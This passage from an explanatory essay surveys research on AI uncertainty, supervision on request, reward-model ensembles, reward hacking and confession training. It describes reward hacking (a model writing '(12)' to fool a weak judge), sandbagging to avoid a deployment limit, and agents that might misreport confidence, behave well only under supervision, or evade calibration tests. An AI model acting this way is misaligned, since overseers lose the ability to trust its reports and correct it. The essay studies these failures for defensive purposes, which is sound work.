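where *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. This is always slower than *T*, so the share of steps with a request shrinks towards zero. It may shrink very slowly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is about 3% of a million steps if one number describes a situation, and 53% if ten do. With ten, it takes 10²² steps to get down to 10%. A robot's camera produces far more than ten numbers. These are worst-case limits, and an agent that starts with some training data could do much better, but Plaut and colleagues say plainly that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

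The theorem also requires the agent to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which seems optimistic given the detectors' results in CoinRun. The mentor must always be available, and its behaviour must belong to a known and limited class of policies. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent's results are only guaranteed to be close to the mentor's.

### A value estimate as the trigger

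*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) comes closer to the original proposal, which was an agent that stops when it no longer expects its reward. The paper's agent hands over to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to a fixed level.

The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially assigns some probability to rewards as low as, say, −100. After long experience of good rewards, it expects them to continue in familiar situations, but it can't rule out −100 in a new kind of situation. If it assigns a 3% chance to receiving −100 from then on, and expects 1 otherwise, its predicted value is 0.03 × (−100) + 0.97 × 1, or about −2. This is below the trigger level of −1, so the mentor takes over. At a 1% chance, the predicted value is about zero, so the agent continues.

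The two results are that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that it never causes a simple kind of unprecedented event by its own choice before a mentor has done so. An event is simple here if a short computer program could recognise it. If the mentors are safe, and so cautious about such events, the agent will be cautious about them too.

The CoinRun critic had learned a single rule for predicting reward, but this agent considers every computable explanation of its experience at once, including those in which the new situation is terrible. No real computer can do that, so practical critics would have to approximate the ideal agent the theorem describes.

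The mentor also has to do much of the work for a long time. Besides handing over control when the safety trigger fires, the agent does so at random to learn from the mentor, with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, and for longer each time. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, the chance of a random handover after a million steps is 1% per step, but each one lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor would still be in control roughly 70% of the time. After a trillion steps, that share would be about 4%.

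### Learning with nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor. For each input, the agent either runs a policy it learned earlier or abstains by doing nothing. Abstaining always earns 0 and doesn't show what the policy would have earned. Running the policy can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount.

They represent unfamiliarity as distance from a central point where the policy is known to work, and assume that the reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. This limits the damage from trying things nearby. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit, an attempt at distance 14 can lose at most 14, which is bad but small over a million steps.

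The algorithm draws a trusted region around the centre and divides it into small cubes. The region's radius is ln *T*, where *T* is the number of steps, so it is about 14 for a million steps. Inside each cube, the algorithm runs the policy until the evidence shows that the average reward there is negative, and abstains there from then on. Outside the region, it always abstains. The average loss per step, compared with always making the better choice, shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

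Two impossibility results explain the algorithm's design. If very distant inputs are common enough, an agent that always tries its policy on the first step can have an infinite expected loss, so caution is necessary. But if every input is far from the centre, no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn well, because there is no safe place to experiment, and a cautious agent may abstain forever.

The theorem assumes that inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, that the agent knows how fast rewards can change, and that doing nothing is safe. The last assumption is true of a chatbot but not of a car in the fast lane. The fallback can instead be a policy such as "pull over", if someone has established that it is safe from wherever the car is. The agent makes errors along the way, and although the theorem keeps each one tolerable over the whole run, a patient on whom the agent tried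 out a cube may still be harmed.

### Supervisors have limits

Plaut argues for supervision on request because there are too many deployed systems to supervise constantly, and people are too slow to approve every action. If agents ask only when unsure, one person might supervise many of them, depending on how often they ask. An agent that makes 200 decisions an hour and asks about 5% of them sends 10 requests an hour. At three minutes per request, one supervisor can handle two such agents.

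When requests pile up, the confidence threshold below which the system asks for help should fall. If delays raise the penalty for asking from 5 to 20, and the penalty for an error is 100, the threshold falls from 95% to 80%. Tired supervisors also make more mistakes, which lowers it further. This is a problem under distribution shift, because one change in the world can make every copy of a system unsure at once, when the requests deserve the most attention. Plaut recommends that agents act cautiously until help arrives and that nobody deploy them in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure against this.

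Most requests look unnecessary, even when the threshold is ideal. In the example with 1,000 cases, the best threshold sent 300 to a person, and the system's own answer would have been right in 230 of them. A supervisor who notices this may start approving requests without looking. The requests were still worth making, because errors in the other 70 cases would have cost 7,000, while all 300 requests cost 1,500.

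The same trade-off applies when the system refuses to answer, except that the user has to find help and may have nobody to ask. Kalai and colleagues tested having a model decline when two of its attempts disagree. For GPT-5, this precaution is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a missing one. Gemini 3 Pro gave up more right answers for each error it avoided, so the precaution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a missing one.

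### What people do with a stated confidence

A system can also show its confidence and let the user decide, which helps because users differ in how much risk of error they can accept. A confidence of 70% is enough for someone settling a bet but not for someone choosing a drug dose. A system that declines to answer below a fixed threshold makes both users accept the developer's choice of risk. But showing the number helps only if people respond to it sensibly.

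In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared those estimates with the models' own probabilities and with whether the answers were right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and were worse than the models' probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations were no more accurate, but they made people more confident.

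The researchers then rewrote the explanations to match the model's probability, with phrases such as "I am not sure" when it was low. People's estimates moved closer to the true accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a system can get this information to users by putting it into the sentence they read. But the probabilities in the experiment were informative to begin with. If a shift has left the probabilities high, people would read "I am sure" in explanations of wrong answers, and they would probably believe it.

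It also measured what people thought of an answer, which only partly determines what they do next. In the study that Constantin described, people with AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", and people like that may overlook a hedge. When a mistake would be serious, a system that withholds its answer and calls in a person doesn't depend on the user noticing the word "probably".

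## Does the confidence output survive optimisation, or a system that would mislead?

A confidence output can be accurate on typical answers but badly wrong about the answer with the highest score. This matters when a system uses the output to choose among plans, or when a developer trains the system to increase it. A system with its own aims might also deliberately report a false number.

### The best-looking plan

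Suppose a system draws up 1,000 plans, each with a true success chance of 50%. Its confidence estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Most of the estimates fall between 40% and 60%, but the largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. The plan with the highest estimate therefore appears to have about an 82% chance of success, although its true chance is still 50%.

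An ordinary calibration test would show little sign of a problem. The expected calibration error (ECE) over all 1,000 plans is about 0.08, or 8 percentage points, which is lower than most trained confidence outputs achieve on unfamiliar questions. But the error on the plan the system would choose is 32 points.

Searching more plans increases the overstatement, but slowly. With 10 plans, the winner appears to have a 65% chance, and with a million, 99%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that if large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, the average overstatement is at most σ√(2 ln *K*), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and *K* is the number of candidates. For 1,000 plans, this limit is 37 points.

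Search is still useful when the plans really differ. If their true chances also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-looking plan appears to have a 96% chance but actually has about 73%, so half of its apparent advantage is real. A developer who knew this could move every estimate halfway back to 50%, and the winner's estimate would then be the correct 73%.

But the right correction depends on which plans the system considers. A more powerful search may reach unusual plans on which the confidence output makes larger errors, and the system selects the plans that large errors make look better than they are.

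### Reward models

Developers of chatbots meet this problem with reward models, which are learned estimates of what people would approve. They usually train one on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better of the two. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and its predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If a reward model scores one answer 2 points above another, it predicts an 88% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Its scores are then used in place of human judgements. In best-of-*N* selection, a language model writes *N* answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward. Both methods search for high scores. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but quality does not.

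*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows the effect with a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As *N*, the number of answers to choose from, grew, the accuracy of the selected answers rose to 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at *N* = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7%. The reward model increasingly picked answers that only looked good, such as long step-by-step solutions that ended in the wrong number.

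### Ensembles of reward models

If a reward model also output an uncertainty estimate for each score, a developer could discount the unreliable scores. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried to get these estimates from an ensemble. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained the copies on human comparisons of summaries. For each copy, each comparison had an equal chance of counting double or not at all. They measured uncertainty by how much the copies disagreed.

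The researchers first used disagreement to choose training data. If disagreement shows what an ensemble has yet to learn, the ensemble should learn the most from comparisons with high disagreement. They used this measure to select 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, but the ensemble learned no more from them than from a random selection.

To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels from another trained model, whose probabilities they knew exactly. The correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.25 with three copies and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model.

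Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested that suspicion by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed on answers selected for high scores. For both summaries and chat replies, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time.

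Ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that shared pretraining. Both did better than single reward models, but neither stopped reward hacking entirely. Optimising summaries for factual accuracy made them too short, and optimising them for general quality made them too long. Chat replies became formulaic in layout. All the reward models in an ensemble scored these features highly, so averaging their scores could not remove the error.

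### What shared errors do to an average

The loss from shared errors follows from a standard formula. If *J* estimators each have errors with standard deviation σ, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

When ρ is 0, using ten estimators cuts the standard deviation from 10 points to 3.2. When ρ is 0.5, it cuts it only to 7.4, and adding more estimators would never bring it below 7.1. The table shows the effect for plans that all have a true chance of 50%.

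| Plans compared | Best plan appears to have: one estimator | Ten, independent errors | Ten, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 60% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 65% | 86% |

Correlations of this size are realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

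Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every judge gives long answers 10 points too many. The scores would be the same if the judges were accurate and long answers really were 10 points better, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting shared errors requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions. A stronger judge is an imperfect substitute for that evidence, because when it is wrong and the other judges are right, the others appear to share an error.

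In an experiment with real reward models, averaging their scores helped modestly. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and at least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score from five reward models gave a correct answer for 10%. Across all the reward models, averaging five instead of using one raised this share by about 3 percentage points, and it much more clearly reduced how far the winning answer's score was overstated. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably picked more correct answers than the plain average.

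Adding more models to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as such an ensemble grows, training converges on whatever ranks highest under the biased average.

### Acting on a low estimate

Pessimism means acting on a low estimate within the range of uncertainty. Suppose one plan has an estimated 80% chance of success, give or take 5 points, and another has 85%, give or take 20. The second plan has the higher estimate, but the first ranks higher, at 75% to 65%, if we subtract each plan's margin from its estimate. Under this ranking, overestimating a plan's chance doesn't raise its rank if the margin grows by as much as the estimate.

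Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are versions of one formula. Given a range of plausible rewards *r* for an answer, the pessimistic reward is

−β log(average of e^(−*r*/β)).

A smaller β makes the result more pessimistic. The result approaches the lowest plausible reward as β shrinks towards zero, and the plain average as β grows. If the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution, the result is their mean minus a penalty equal to their variance divided by 2β.

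If eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2, the average is 1.2, which is positive despite the two low scores. At β = 1 the pessimistic reward is −0.46, because the low scores count for more. The variance approximation can lower the reward too much when the scores split into two groups like this. At β = 0.25 it gives −3.9, which is lower than any of the ten scores, while the full formula gives −1.6.

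Hahami and colleagues stress that all of this depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. With five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 70%. If all ten models share an error and score a bad answer at 2, the pessimistic reward is also 2, whatever the value of β.

### How far a penalty helps

Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, estimates uncertainty from how unfamiliar an answer is instead of from disagreement. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers to GSM8K problems. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward as a penalty. The table shows the highest accuracy at any *N*, then the accuracy at *N* = 512. "Penalty alone" means choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model.

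| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On familiar questions, the penalty removed most of the damage from a long search. It also helped on the two unfamiliar sets, but ignoring the reward model helped more. A developer would have needed to know in advance how little to trust the reward model on those sets, which is the information the uncertainty estimate was supposed to provide.

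One of the paper's examples suggests that the penalty detects departures from the usual format. The reward model had ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. That solution ignored the required format for the final answer, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty also moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first. A wrong answer in the usual format would presumably avoid the penalty.

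Other recent results are also encouraging, but in narrow settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that discounting uncertain rewards led to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but the tests used simple grid worlds. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model itself to give low scores where it might be wrong, so that a developer can optimise against it without further precautions.

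Choosing an uncertainty estimate is still largely trial and error. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods of estimating uncertainty in reward models, and none was consistently best. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether a method that scores better on uncertainty also reduces reward hacking.

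Pessimism also penalises good new ideas, because they are unfamiliar too. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a selection rule that provably eliminates reward hacking, but says the rule may be too conservative in practice. An agent that can ask a person or run a small trial can reduce this problem, because each answer narrows the uncertainty and so shrinks the penalty on a good plan.

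### A system with reasons to misreport

The errors described so far are accidental ones that a search finds. A system with its own aims could also misreport its confidence deliberately. If people take over whenever confidence is below 95%, a system that wants to stay in control has a reason to report 96%. A system that wants to avoid a task, or to appear less capable than it is, has a reason to report 40%.

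Calibration tests would catch a system that often misreported its confidence, but they would miss one that did so rarely. If a system reports honestly on 9,999 answers and falsely on one, its expected calibration error (ECE) changes by at most 0.0001. A system could also evade the tests by reporting honestly whenever it appeared to be under test.

Plaut, who wants agents to ask for help when unsure, accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the method as part of the training that aligns agents, not as a monitor for catching misaligned ones after deployment. That training can continue after deployment and should leave the agent unsure of its own objective.

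Suppose such an agent is a coffee-making robot that estimates a 90% chance that its owner does not care about the vase in its way. Knocking the vase over saves time and is worth 1 if the owner does not care, but −10 if the owner does. Going ahead is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, and leaving the vase alone is worth 0. If asking subtracts 0.2, then asking first and knocking the vase over only if the owner does not care is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average. The robot asks because the answer helps it achieve its goal, and falsely reporting certainty would only deprive it of that answer.

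The incentive to ask disappears if the robot is sure of its objective. A robot whose only objective is speed gains nothing by asking and loses the 0.2. So Plaut's reply holds for an agent in which training has produced real uncertainty about the goal, which is difficult to produce and to check for. In CoinRun, ordinary training left an agent with one fixed habit and no sign of doubt about the coin. Rewarding an agent for asking would not guarantee such uncertainty either, because the agent may learn to ask when asking is rewarded without being unsure of anything.

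The incentive can also disappear later. If the agent's candidate goals don't include the one people want, as could happen in CoinRun, asking questions may only make the agent certain of a wrong goal.

Plaut also treats the move from supervised to unsupervised operation as a distribution shift, and a deceptive agent behaves well when supervised and badly when unsupervised. An agent trained to flag unfamiliar situations would ideally flag this shift, but a deceptive agent would benefit from not flagging it. Developers therefore still need a check that does not rely on the agent's cooperation, and Plaut does not claim that the method provides one.

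### Confessions

Another approach changes what a system gains by being honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, that the model writes after its answer when asked. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward it got by cheating. Keeping the rewards separate also removes the incentive to spoil an answer to make a low confidence look accurate.

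OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as exploiting a flawed test or making up facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to be a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess. If the model misbehaved in half of all responses, it failed to confess in about 9% of the cases where it misbehaved.

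In the most informative experiment, a weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

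In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may cheat on a task and still confess, because an honest confession is easier to produce than an honest solution. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. The trick then earns more reward. But afterwards it is easy for the model to show how the trick worked and for a judge to check it. If the judge accepts that admission more often than it would accept a denial, confessing earns more reward, even though the judge can be fooled.

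The argument is weaker for misconduct that leaves no evidence. A judge has to accept most denials, because a model that did nothing wrong will also deny wrongdoing. If the judge accepts 95% of the denials it can't disprove and 90% of admissions, a false denial that it can't disprove earns more reward on average than an admission. A capable system that could predict which denials would succeed might learn to confess only when it expected to be caught.

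The evidence doesn't yet cover a system that would mislead. OpenAI's tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer, but were not designed to give it reasons to lie in its confession. Even before the training, the model confessed fairly well, and its omissions did not appear deliberate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty.

Barak and colleagues' comparison of confessions before and after training fits this reading. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. After misbehaving, the trained model more often stated outright that it had failed an objective, where before training it might have said it was unsure.

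The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The confessions seemed to get worse in this test. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases, but the motive is the most important part of the confession for anyone worried about strategic misreporting.

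A confession also follows a fixed form, so it may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. The model's written reasoning sometimes reveals them. In many of Barak and colleagues' comparisons, a monitor did better with the reasoning than with the confession, although those tests mostly concerned the influence of hints and biases, not wrongdoing.

Another possible drawback is that confession training adjusts the same weights that produce the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a separate set of added weights that stay switched off while the main model answers, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour. The paper also describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions went on to admit to hidden objectives. This is some evidence that honesty can carry over to cases outside the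 training.

Almost all of the missed confessions in OpenAI's study came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model had not noticed. Unnoticed mistakes are where a confidence output is needed most. A chatbot that names a dead Pope as the current one can honestly report that it answered accurately and had no doubts. Rewarding it for honesty would not change that report, because the report is already honest. The form's section on uncertainties could help if the chatbot recognised that the answer depends on the date and noted that its information might be out of date.
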